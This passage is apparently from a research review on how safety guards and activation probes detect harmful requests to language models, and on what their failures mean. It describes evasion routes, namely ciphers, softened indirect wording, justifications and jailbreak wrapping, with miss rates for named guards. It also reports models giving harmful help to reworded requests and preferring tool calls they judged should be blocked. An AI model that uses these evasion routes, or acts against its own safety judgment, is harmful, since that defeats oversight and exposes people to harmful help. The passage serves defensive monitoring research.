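Without the holdout, the guard seemed to have read nearly every harmful request it let through. With the holdout, Zhang and colleagues report a policy failure only under alteration A, because only those ranges exclude zero. The rate there is about 8 per 100 for Llama Guard and 7 per 100 for WildGuard. They regard these numbers as lower bounds, since the new probe probably misses some requests that the guards did represent.

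But even an uninformative probe would count about a quarter of the passed requests as represented, so a quarter seems the right baseline, not zero. WildGuard passed 29 harmful requests under alteration A, and the probe counted 6.8 of them as represented, or 23%. By this measure, those requests looked no more harmful than harmless ones. Llama Guard's share is 48%, about twice that baseline, but it is based on only 17 requests. So the evidence for policy failures is weak in Llama Guard and close to absent in WildGuard.

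Across the six combinations, the probe still counted 63% to 79% of all harmful requests as represented, so its high scores went mostly to requests that the guards blocked. One would expect this if the guards only weakly represented the harm in most of the requests they let through.

There is also little sign of an internal–output gap under alteration A. Llama Guard blocked 83% of the harmful requests and 29% of the harmless ones. Treated as a two-value score, this verdict has an AUROC of 0.77, the same as the probe's. For WildGuard, the verdict's AUROC is 0.74 and the probe's is 0.77. The difference between the two verdict logits would be a fairer comparison for the probe, and would probably do better than the verdict alone. Under alteration B, the probe has a clearer lead over Llama Guard's verdict (0.845 against 0.765), but the guard's main problem there is false alarms. It blocked 39%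 of harmless requests and missed only 8% of harmful ones.

For most of the other alterations, it is still unknown whether the guards read the requests they let through. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests under any of the 12 ciphers. It is plausible that the guards couldn't read the ciphers, since their underlying models couldn't read most of them, but the probe adds no evidence for this. Under one surface alteration, Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests and WildGuard blocked none. Neither guard's probe passed the controls for that alteration, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

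These findings all come from linear probes on two guards and one set of English requests, and they are correlational. Zhang and colleagues propose erasing the probe's direction from the activations to see whether the verdict changes, but they haven't done this.

### When the signal is present but weak

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, ran a causal test on a similar problem. They studied three chat models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training data, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Yoruba and Khmer. As with disguised text, the models may have failed to recognize the harm, or they may have recognized it and failed to refuse.

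The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction v from the well-resourced languages by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. This direction also separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of them. In the well-resourced languages, erasing it in the middle layers almost eliminated refusals of harmful requests in Qwen2.5-7B and reduced them to below 15% in the other two models, which shows that the direction influences refusal in those languages. Adding a multiple of v to the activations restored many refusals in the poorly resourced languages.

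The title overstates the result. Harmful requests in the low-resource languages scored lower along v, and the models needed more of v added before they refused. The signal was present but often too weak to trigger a refusal. This is partly a failure of representation, and adding v supplies the signal that was weak. The same may be true of disguised text, in which case a strict choice between "unread" and "unenforced" would be misleading.

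If the guard's scores are merely lower on disguised requests, a new threshold should help. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the target language often improved a classifier based on v. Developers could try the same with the guard's verdict logits on disguised requests before turning to its activations.

### Checking other claims that a judge "knew"

Zhang and colleagues advise treating any uncontrolled count of policy failures as an upper bound. The inflation from a missing control varies by experiment. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, probes trained on plain requests separated harmful from harmless altered ones almost perfectly in four chat models. When the probes were tested on altered versions of requests they had not been trained on, their AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, and the researchers withdrew the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes for errors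 in models' reasoning. Keeping all variants of a problem together in either the training or the test data changed their AUROC by no more than 0.003.

The control matters most when the test texts are altered copies of the training texts. This could happen in the experiment proposed above for guards misled by refusals, which would train a probe on unaltered replies and test it on altered ones. The altered replies would have to be made from replies that weren't in the training set.

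Harm probes also need to be compared with a text-only classifier. In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), harm probes on ordinary chat models were more than 98% accurate on familiar datasets, but simple classifiers based on word counts mostly exceeded 95%. The probes often failed on new data. The accuracy of one probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on harmful requests from another benchmark. The probes also still flagged most requests after Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content with something harmless and kept the sentence structure.

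In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested one harm direction on eleven datasets, leaving each out of the training data in turn. Its average AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.557 for random directions, but a classifier based on word frequencies also averaged 0.728. The direction did much better than the classifier on one set of regulatory cases and worse on several other datasets, so the equal averages don't mean that the two methods always detect the same thing.

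Comparing a probe with random directions can also be a demanding test. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), probes transferred from one task to another sometimes had high AUROCs, but many of these were within the range that random directions produced. Shuffling the labels doesn't test whether a random direction would do as well, because it keeps the probe's direction fixed.

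A word-count classifier trained on plain text would have little to work with under most disguises, so the guards must have recovered something from the altered text to produce the surviving results of Zhang and colleagues. But they may have recovered individual words without the meaning of the request. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that harm probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard's internal reading of harm also changes with how bluntly someone phrases a request.

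## Harmful requests in indirect wording

A person can get a harmful request past a guard without a cipher, by writing it in ordinary English that implies its aim instead of stating it. In Sripad Karne's *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, the guards' internal readings of harm fell along with their verdicts as the wording of a request softened. This suggests that guards which wrongly answer "safe" are failing to recognise the harm rather than failing to report it, even though they can read the text without difficulty.

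### One request at three levels of explicitness

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them so that each existed in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Two annotators checked 100 of these sets. One judged that all three versions were requests for the same thing in 97% of the sets, and the other in 100%. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of the sets, but often disagreed with the intended order of the direct and blunt versions. The contrast between the indirect version and the other two is therefore the most reliable.

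The protected model was Gemma-4-31B-IT. Karne sampled eight replies to each version of a request and counted the request as answered if at least one reply gave the requested help. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests in blunt wording, 71 in direct wording and 340 in indirect wording. It refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in at least one softer wording.

Softer wording mostly obtained the same help from Gemma. Because an indirect request could also be a milder one, which the model may be right to answer, Karne had two automated graders compare Gemma's answers with the original request instead of the softened one. For 297 of the 344 requests, both graders judged at least one answer harmful. Annotators read 200 of the answers and judged nearly all of them harmful.

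Karne then ran four guards on the requests, setting each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts. One guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict.

| Guard | Flagged, blunt | Flagged, indirect | Recall, indirect and refused by Gemma | Recall, indirect and answered by Gemma | Missed, of the 344 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
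| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard 7B | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% | 153 |

A guard adds little by catching a request that the model would refuse anyway, so recall matters more on the requests the model answers. Every guard had lower recall on these than on the requests the model refused. The pattern was similar with Qwen3-32B as the protected model, where even the best guard missed 195 of the 470 harmful requests that the model answered.

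Some of these misses come from the threshold. WildGuard's verdict probability separates indirect harmful requests from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and loosening the threshold until WildGuard flags 10% of ordinary prompts cuts its misses from 177 to 39. Few products could tolerate that many false alarms, but WildGuard's output does contain information that distinguishes these requests from ordinary prompts. Llama Guard 3 has an AUROC of only 0.70 on the indirect requests and still misses 272 of the 344 at the looser threshold.

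### Harm readings inside the guards

To see what the guards represented, Karne calculated a harm direction in Qwen3Guard from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, using the same difference-of-averages method as Aziz and colleagues. A request's harm reading is its position along this direction at the last token before the verdict, measured in standard deviations of the readings for ordinary prompts. The harm readings for the 344 requests were 2.1 standard deviations lower in the version that Gemma answered than in the blunt version.

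The harm reading comes from each guard's own activations, so the result bears directly on whether guards know more internally than their verdicts show. With a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary prompts, the reading from Qwen3Guard caught 13% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, while Qwen3Guard's verdict caught 26%. In Llama Guard 3, the reading caught 3% and the verdict 4%. Neither guard had a better internal assessment along this direction than its verdict showed, and Qwen3Guard's verdict evidently used information that the reading missed.

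Karne also tested whether explicitness itself drives the verdict by steering Qwen3Guard's activations at eight layers. The steering pushes them in the direction they move, on average, when a request goes from indirect to blunt. At a strength α of 1, the push is as large as this average change. Karne estimated the change from half of the requests, then applied the steering to the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma had answered. The table shows how many of these Qwen3Guard flagged.

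| Strength α | Explicitness direction | Same, with the harm direction removed | Explicitness direction from harmless prompts | Random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

Making the activations look blunter changed the verdict, even though the text stayed the same. A direction learned only from harmless prompts, which Karne had also rewritten at three levels, worked nearly as well. Qwen3Guard therefore seems to treat bluntness as a sign of harm.

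The test leaves open whether the guard also separately detected the harm. Karne reports the test only on harmful requests, and steering harmless ones in the same way would help settle the question. If Qwen3Guard flagged those as well, the steering would produce "unsafe" regardless of content. If it still called them safe, it must have distinguished the two kinds of request before the steering, which would be evidence of a hidden assessment.

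### Retraining a guard on softened requests

Karne next fine-tuned Qwen3Guard with LoRA on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered 105 of those 197 when they were worded indirectly. Each version below uses a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Training examples | Recall, indirect and answered | False alarms, indirect harmless prompts | False alarms, harmless prompts with alarming words |
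| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests at three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| Same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for drifting from the original guard | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

When all the indirectly worded training examples were harmful, the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm and flagged harmless requests too. Adding harmless requests at all three levels of indirectness removed most of these false alarms and kept recall at 89%. The original guard's recall is only 68%, even with a threshold that lets it flag 10% of ordinary prompts, so retraining improved how well the guard ranks harmful requests above harmless ones and didn't just move its threshold.

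The guard still raised more false alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process. A common remedy is to train on safe prompts that sound harmful, but adding 1,350 of these from an existing benchmark lowered average recall on 24 other sets of harmful requests from 55% back to its earlier 44%. Those safe prompts are often indirect themselves, so the guard apparently learned to discount indirect phrasing.

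Retraining also changed the harm reading. In one retrained guard, 95% of the answered indirect requests had harm readings above the threshold, the same share as its verdict flagged, although many of these requests were in its training data. Since the weights had changed, this result doesn't show what the original activations contained. A better test would keep the original guard frozen and train a probe on its activations for the same three-level examples. If that probe also reached 89% on new requests, the original activations contained the information in a form that neither the verdict nor Karne's harm direction picked up. Without that test, there is strong evidence that the guard's usual harm signal weakens as the wording softens, but weaker evidence that nothing in the activations could identify these requests.

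### Latent Guard and the protected model

The protected model might detect harm that a separate guard misses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that a chat model's internal representation of harm is more reliable than its decision to refuse. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token before the reply. The later token is the last of a few fixed formatting tokens that the software adds after every request. Attention lets activations at both tokens draw on the whole request. At the earlier token, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, and at the later one by whether the model would refuse.

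To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions differ, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", even though the same steering makes a model refuse ordinary requests. This is causal evidence that the two directions have different effects.

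They turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It scores a request x by comparing its activations at the earlier token with the average activations for known harmful requests, μ⁺, and known harmless ones, μ⁻:

score(x) = average over layers ℓ of [cos(h_ℓ, μ_ℓ⁺) − cos(h_ℓ, μ_ℓ⁻)]

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Latent Guard flags a request when the score is zero or more. On requests that used persuasion, it was 75% accurate with a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

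Karne's results are much less favourable. Of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, a version of Latent Guard built on Gemma's activations detected 24%, and two probes trained on 3,000 labelled prompts detected 21% and 22%. The three detectors caught 66% to 71% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused. Gemma's harm reading was 3.8 standard deviations lower for the versions it answered than for the blunt versions of the same 344 requests. So Gemma seems to have answered many of these requests partly because its activations represented them as less harmful, and a detector built on those activations has the same weakness.

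Combining detectors didn't help much either. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the four guards and three internal detectors while holding false alarms at 1%. Only one pair did better than the best single guard, and only when Karne averaged the two detectors' scores.

### A judgment of the request or a plan to refuse

A detector that reads the protected model can succeed by predicting its refusals, which would make it useless as an independent check. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, write the score s that a detector gives to request x, using the activations of model m, as

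s_m(x) = a_m J_m(x) + b_m P_m(x) + error

J is the model's judgment of the request, based on features such as the topic and the requested act. P is the plan, the model's tendency to refuse it. The weights a and b determine how much J and P contribute to the detector's score. A detector with a large b can do well on a benchmark, but a framing that gets the model to answer will also lower the detector's score.

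Nobody can read a and b off a score, because the judgment and the plan depend on many of the same features. The researchers instead looked at requests that one model refuses and another answers. For models A and B, let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's score predicts A's own refusals on those requests, and π_BA the same for B. Their measure of coupling to the decision is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both scores reflect only how harmful the text looks, they rank the requests the same way. B refused exactly the requests that A answered, so if A's score predicted A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, B's score would predict B's refusals with an AUROC of 0.3, and Π would be zero. If each score instead follows its own model's decision, both AUROCs are high and Π is positive. The probability that a model's reply opens with a refusal almost entirely reflects the model's plan, and it has a Π of 0.49. A score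 that reflects a plan shared by all models would also have a Π of zero, so a low Π doesn't prove that a score is a judgment.

Mishra and colleagues tested 38 ways of reading activations on 15 open models. Latent Guard's Π was 0.05 at the last token of the request and 0.42 at the last token before the reply. This supports the distinction Zhao and colleagues drew between the two tokens.

### Detection at a matched false-alarm rate

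Any detector can catch more harmful requests by flagging more requests overall. For a fair comparison, Mishra and colleagues treated each model's own refusals as a detector and set the other detectors to the same false-alarm rate. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused 4.5% of the harmless test requests and 28.0% of the harmful ones. At the same false-alarm rate, Latent Guard caught 21.3% of the harmful requests at the earlier token and 36.2% at the later token.

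The test set had 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, reworded so that their phrasing suggests the wrong label. Some harmful requests included a justification, some harmless ones included alarming words, and some of both kinds were placed inside elaborate jailbreak prompts. The table gives medians over the 15 models. The probes and the text classifiers learned from the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples.

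| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's own refusal | | | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, original recipe | Activations, end of request | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, original recipe | Activations, just before reply | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Linear probe | Activations, end of request | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network | Activations, end of request | 0.81 | 36.0% |
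| Word-frequency classifier | Text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Text | 0.81 | 39.5% |

At the token just before the reply, Latent Guard caught 44% of harmful requests, while the models' own refusals caught 32%. The typical gain within a single model was smaller, about 7 percentage points. Refusal directions at the same token did about as well, which suggests that the gain comes from measuring more finely how close the model is to refusing. An answer counts as the same "yes" whether or not the model nearly refused, but a graded score can distinguish the two cases.

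Other results support this explanation. When the linear probe at the later token was trained on more harm labels, it fell from 8 points above refusal with 100 examples per class to 2.5 points below it with 2,000, and its Π also fell. More labels should have helped if that token held a judgment of harm. Across all 38 readings, those with a Π of at least 0.25 beat refusal, while those with a Π of 0.18 or less had no clear advantage.

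Part of the gain also comes from how the researchers labelled refusals. They searched each reply for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial, sanitised or reworded refusals. The later token also flagged some requests that models fully answered, so its advantage isn't entirely due to labelling errors, but better labels could shrink it considerably.

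### What activations add to the text

The activations at the end of the request are closer to an independent judgment, but they are hardly better than the text for identifying harmful requests. A linear probe on these activations beat the word-frequency classifier and roughly tied with a linear classifier on sentence embeddings (vectors from a small, separate language model). Most of what the probe found could be learned from the harm labels and the wording of the requests alone.

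There were two exceptions. On requests framed with a justification, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's, and the difference was clear in all 15 models. The probes were also much better at not flagging harmless requests that contained alarming words. However, at a threshold set on those requests, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrapping, compared with 4% for refusal. Activations therefore hold some information that the embedding classifiers missed, but the probes needed 500 to 2,000 labeled examples per class to use it.

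Mishra and colleagues also explain why Latent Guard and similar probes had looked robust. With a threshold set on ordinary harmless prompts, the linear probe flagged 79% of the jailbreak-wrapped harmful requests that models had answered, but it also flagged 35% of the harmless test requests. Much of the apparent robustness was therefore a tendency to flag anything unusual. At the same false-alarm rate, Llama Guard 3 did better than the original Latent Guard in every model.

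Adding a justification to a request and wording it indirectly affect Llama Guard 3 differently. Of the requests it flagged in plain wording, it flagged only 11% when they came with a justification. Yet its scores ranked these reworded requests almost as well as the plain ones, with an AUROC at most 0.03 lower, so a new threshold could recover many of them. On Karne's indirect requests, its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.70, a drop that no change of threshold can reverse. A justification may leave the harmful request plainly stated, whereas indirect wording removes the plain statement that the guard relies on.

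### Harmful and harmless twins

Indirect wording makes harmful requests look harmless, while legitimate requests about dangerous subjects can look harmful, as when a security team wants to analyse malware that someone else wants to deploy. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested this with 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and a similar form, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand.

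The main experiment used 70 pairs and five models, which read the requests without being asked to judge them. For each model, Schwarz calculated a harm direction from 100 plainly harmful and 100 ordinary requests and chose a threshold that would catch about 95% of harmful ones. The AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on new requests of this broad kind, but between 0.701 and 0.860 on the twins. The unchanged thresholds caught 94% to 100% of the harmful twins but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

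The activations distinguished the twins to some extent, with the harmful request in a pair scoring higher 83% to 93% of the time. But a harmless request on one topic often scored higher than a harmful request on another, so no single threshold worked well. Even when Schwarz chose thresholds using other twins, the average of the two error rates was between 23% and 33%. Other classifiers trained on the same broad data blocked at most 21% of harmless twins, but caught only 20% to 67% of harmful ones.

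Training the probes on the twins solved most of the problem. In the three models Schwarz tested this way, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs outside their training data. But text classifiers trained on the twins also reached 0.91 to 0.96, which means that much of the distinction could be made from the wording alone.

Schwarz got a more telling result by finding a direction without twin labels, using about 3,000 separate requests from many harmful and harmless categories and correcting for how activations ordinarily vary together. This raised the AUROC on the 70 pairs to between 0.945 and 0.974. The activations therefore contained a distinction that a cruder probe had largely missed. The experiment also changed the reference data, the prompt format and how tokens were combined, so it isn't clear which change mattered. With thresholds from the separate requests, these probes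 still blocked 13% to 26% of harmless twins.

This calls for caution about Karne's guards, whose harm readings came from a similarly simple difference of averages. A low reading shows that one direction failed to detect harm, but a better-designed probe might detect more.

### Probes that learn phrasing and trigger words

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues also identified two of the surface features that their harm probes relied on, one of which was phrasing. They replaced the harmful content in AdvBench requests with harmless content, and a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly classified only 20.6% of the resulting requests as harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased those same requests, the probe classified 96.0% correctly. The typical phrasing of a harmful request was evidently enough to make the probe classify it as harmful.

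Individual words also triggered false alarms. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that contain words such as "kill". Schwarz's harm directions flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest but blocked most of the harmless twins. A probe that passes one test of alarming but harmless text may therefore still fail another.

Using a larger model or a different layer did not fix the problem. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct using one harmful dataset and tested it on HarmBench, where it detected only 13.0% of the harmful requests, a smaller share than the probe on the 8B model. Probes on early, middle and final layers all lost more than 50 percentage points of accuracy on new data.

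When Wang and colleagues asked three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters directly whether requests were harmful, the models classified between 96.5% and 100% of them correctly on each of four datasets, including HarmBench. Their verdicts were far more accurate than the probe, the reverse of the internal–output gap that many of these studies were designed to find. However, the harmful requests were plainly worded, and Wang and colleagues didn't report the models' verdicts on the versions with harmless content, so the models may rely on some of the same cues as the probe for their verdicts.

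The comparison also favors the verdict, because the probes used activations from a model that had received only the request, without the safety question. Tillman and Mossing found with GPT-4o that asking the safety question first can make the relevant information easier for a probe to extract. A fairer test would use activations recorded after the question and compare the probe with the verdict from the same run, on indirect requests and twins as well as plain requests.

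## Reviewing code and agent actions

When a developer fixes a security flaw, the versions of the function before and after the fix form a pair much like Schwarz's harmful and harmless twins. They do the same job and share most of their text, but only the earlier version is vulnerable. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, used such pairs to test whether a model's activations contain information about security that its answers lack.

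AI agents now write much of the code in new software, faster than people can review it. The most widely used agents run on closed models, so customers can't read those models' activations. But customers can review the agent's code with an open-weight model and read that model's activations.

### A function and its fixed version

Wiryadi tested five reviewer models with 7 to 33 billion parameters and trained a single linear probe for each. The training data were Python functions from before and after fixes for four types of weakness, including SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into ordinary input. The test used 234 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of other types. Developers had fixed 147 of them by changing a single function, which gives the cleanest comparison. The probe scores each function separately, and a pair counts as correct if the vulnerable version scores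 higher than the fixed one, so guessing would get 50% right.

Pairing functions that have the same purpose prevents a probe from using purpose as a cue. Code that handles uploads is probably vulnerable more often than code that formats dates, so a probe could do fairly well on a mixed collection of functions just by detecting what they are for. On pairs, such a probe would identify the vulnerable function only about half the time.

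The table gives the share of the 147 pairs that each method ranked correctly. Every figure except the probe's uses the probability that the reviewer answers "yes" when asked whether the function contains a vulnerability.

| Reviewer | "Yes" probability after written reasoning | With worked examples | Plain prompt | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 49.3% | 50.3% | 63.4% |
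| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 57.8% | 44.5% | 43.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 55.5% | 56.5% | 49.0% | 66.2% |
| Devstral Small | 53.1% | 45.6% | 48.6% | 66.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 44.7% | 35.4% | 33.6% | 60.8% |

The probe did better than the verdict probability in every comparison, and its 95% confidence interval was above 50% for all five models. But its lead over the verdict probability after written reasoning was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder, the model whose probabilities most often ranked pairs in the wrong order. Reversing DeepSeek-Coder's ranking under the plain prompt would rank about 66% of pairs correctly instead of 33.6%, which is more than the probe does. These figures come from a smaller set of pairs because the model often failed to give a verdict under that prompt. A few labelled pairs would be enough to discover that the ranking needs reversing, and the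 probe needed labels too.

Pairing doesn't remove cues that come from the fix itself. Fixes often add a check, which makes the fixed function longer, and the probe would have learned this from the training pairs. Four of the five probes used each activation dimension's maximum over the function, which tends to rise with length. Wiryadi doesn't report a text-only baseline. A rule that always picks the shorter function as the vulnerable one would be an easy first check.

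### Why written verdicts fail to separate a pair

When Wiryadi compared the reviewer's written answers instead of their probabilities, the reviewer gave both functions the same verdict in 72% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and prompt. It answered "yes" to the vulnerable function and "no" to the fixed one in only 1% to 13%.

This follows largely from the yes-or-no format. Two nearly identical functions will usually get similar probabilities, say 0.81 and 0.78, so the reviewer answers "yes" to both. Its answers differ only if the threshold falls between the two probabilities. A reviewer that gives both functions the same answer is right about exactly one of them, which helps explain why the written verdicts were 49% to 52% accurate on held-out pairs of the four trained types. The probes were 72% to 77% accurate on the same pairs.

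Wiryadi concludes that the probabilities contain a signal that is missing from the written verdict. The table gives little support for this, because the probabilities ranked the pairs at or below chance unless the reviewer reasoned first. The written verdict would have failed on most pairs even if the probabilities had ranked them well, so its failure isn't evidence of hidden knowledge.

### From ranking pairs to reviewing code

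A win rate of 61% to 67% means the probe gives the fixed function the higher score in at least a third of pairs. Reviewing new code is also harder, because there is no fixed version to compare it with. The probe would need a threshold that works across unrelated functions, and Wiryadi says this is the main missing step. Schwarz's probes ranked 83% to 93% of twins correctly but still had no good common threshold.

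Suppose, generously, that the probe flagged 65% of vulnerable functions and 35% of safe ones at some threshold. If 100 of 10,000 functions were vulnerable, it would flag 65 of them and 3,465 safe ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged functions would be vulnerable, compared with 1% of functions picked at random.

The probe may be more useful when there are two versions to compare, such as when an agent edits a function and a reviewer wants to know whether the edit made it less safe. Performance also depends on the type of weakness. On real vulnerabilities of the types used in training, the probes for the two Qwen models ranked 76% and 80% of pairs correctly, but those for the other three models did little better than on new types. In preliminary tests on weaknesses found mostly in C and C++, the probes did no better than chance.

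### Catching wrong answers with a fixed amount of review

Reviewers who have time to check a fixed number of items can take the worst-scoring ones, so they don't need a calibrated threshold. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested probes this way on mathematical reasoning. Three open models solved problems from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems), and each then answered "YES" or "NO" to whether its own solution was correct.

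The baseline was the probability of "YES" as a share of the combined probability of "YES" and "NO". The probe read the same run of the model at the point where the verdict was due. Instead of the residual stream, it used the separate outputs of the attention heads, before the layer mixes them together. To choose among the heads, Gulati and Wunder computed for each head j the direction that best separates right from wrong solutions in the training data,

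w_j = Σ_j⁻¹(μ_j¹ − μ_j⁰)

where μ_j¹ and μ_j⁰ are the head's average outputs for right and wrong solutions, and Σ_j describes how its outputs vary within each group. They kept the 32 heads that separated the training solutions best and trained five small neural networks on their combined outputs, averaging the results.

The last two columns of the table give the share of all wrong answers that a person would find by checking the 5% of answers with the lowest scores.

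| Model and problems | Wrong answers | AUROC, "YES" probability | AUROC, probe | Errors found, "YES" probability | Errors found, probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.873 | 0.858 | 30.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20.0% | 25.4% |
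| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 0.848 | 0.888 | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8.0% | 10.1% |

The probe found more errors in all six cases. The low figures in the bottom rows are misleading, because checking 5% of answers can find only a small share of the errors when errors are common. Llama got almost half of the MATH problems wrong, so even a perfect ranking would find only about 10% of its errors. The probe came very close to that. Nearly every answer it selected was wrong, compared with about 79% of those selected by the "YES" probability.

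What matters to users is the error rate among the answers that nobody checks. If π is the overall error rate, R the share of errors found and b the share of answers checked, this is

π(1 − R) / (1 − b)

For Gemma on GSM8K, it is 4.7% with the "YES" probability and 3.3% with the probe.

The row for Qwen on GSM8K shows why AUROC can be a poor guide here. The two methods have similar AUROCs, but the probe finds almost a third more errors in the first 5% of answers checked. AUROC averages over every possible amount of review, including amounts too large to be practical. On GSM8K, the probe's advantage disappeared for Qwen and Gemma once people checked 20% of the answers.

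Gulati and Wunder also measured how much better the probe would look against a weaker baseline. For Qwen on GSM8K, the bare verdict has an AUROC of only 0.582. The probe beats that by 0.276 but does no better than the "YES" probability.

### What the reasoning probe reads

Wrong solutions often look different from right ones, so Gulati and Wunder built a detector from seven surface features, such as the number of words, lines and digits in a solution and the size of the final number. Even when they trained it on GSM8K, it separated right from wrong MATH solutions by Llama better than Llama's own "YES" probability did, with an AUROC of 0.771 compared with 0.696. The probe used more than these features. Its AUROC on MATH was still between 0.85 and 0.90 in the three models after they removed the features' linear effects from its inputs.

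The probes didn't transfer well. Those trained on one set of problems and tested on the other lost 0.040 to 0.270 in AUROC, and in five of six cases they did worse than the "YES" probability, which needs no labels. The experiments on the two sets also differed in numerical precision and maximum solution length, so the type of problem may not be the only cause. Each probe was trained on about 7,000 labelled solutions. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same labels, using the "YES" probability and other information from the output.

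It is also unclear whether the probe detects errors or the model's own opinion of its answer. The two usually agree, so correctness labels can't show which one the probe detects. Lu (2026) examined cases where they conflict in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*. Four models answered mathematics and film questions. Lu asked each model whether its answer was correct and kept only the confident judgments. A direction that represents correctness should rank right answers the model rejects above wrong answers it endorses.

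Lu computed a direction from the average difference between right and wrong answers on one subject and tested it on the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher. The part of the signal that carried over between subjects seems to have reflected which answers the model endorsed, even though the labels recorded only correctness.

Lu's result may still help explain the poor transfer, although Lu used simpler probes than Gulati and Wunder did and read the activations before asking the model to judge. Within one set of problems, the probe usually beat the "YES" probability, so it must have used more than the model's stated opinion. But it may partly be a more precise measure of that same opinion, in which case it would tend to miss the errors that the model is most confident are correct. Reporting how many of those errors the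 probe finds would show how serious this problem is.

### Judging an action unsafe and still preferring it

A model can also judge a tool call correctly but not follow that judgment when choosing what to do. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open models scenarios in which an agent has a task, some facts, a set of tools and stated policies that restrict what it may do, for example by requiring consent or approval. In separate prompts, they asked each model to judge a proposed tool call as "ALLOW" or "BLOCK" and to choose the next call. They measured this choice by comparing the probabilities of the possible calls, so the agents didn't carry out any of them.

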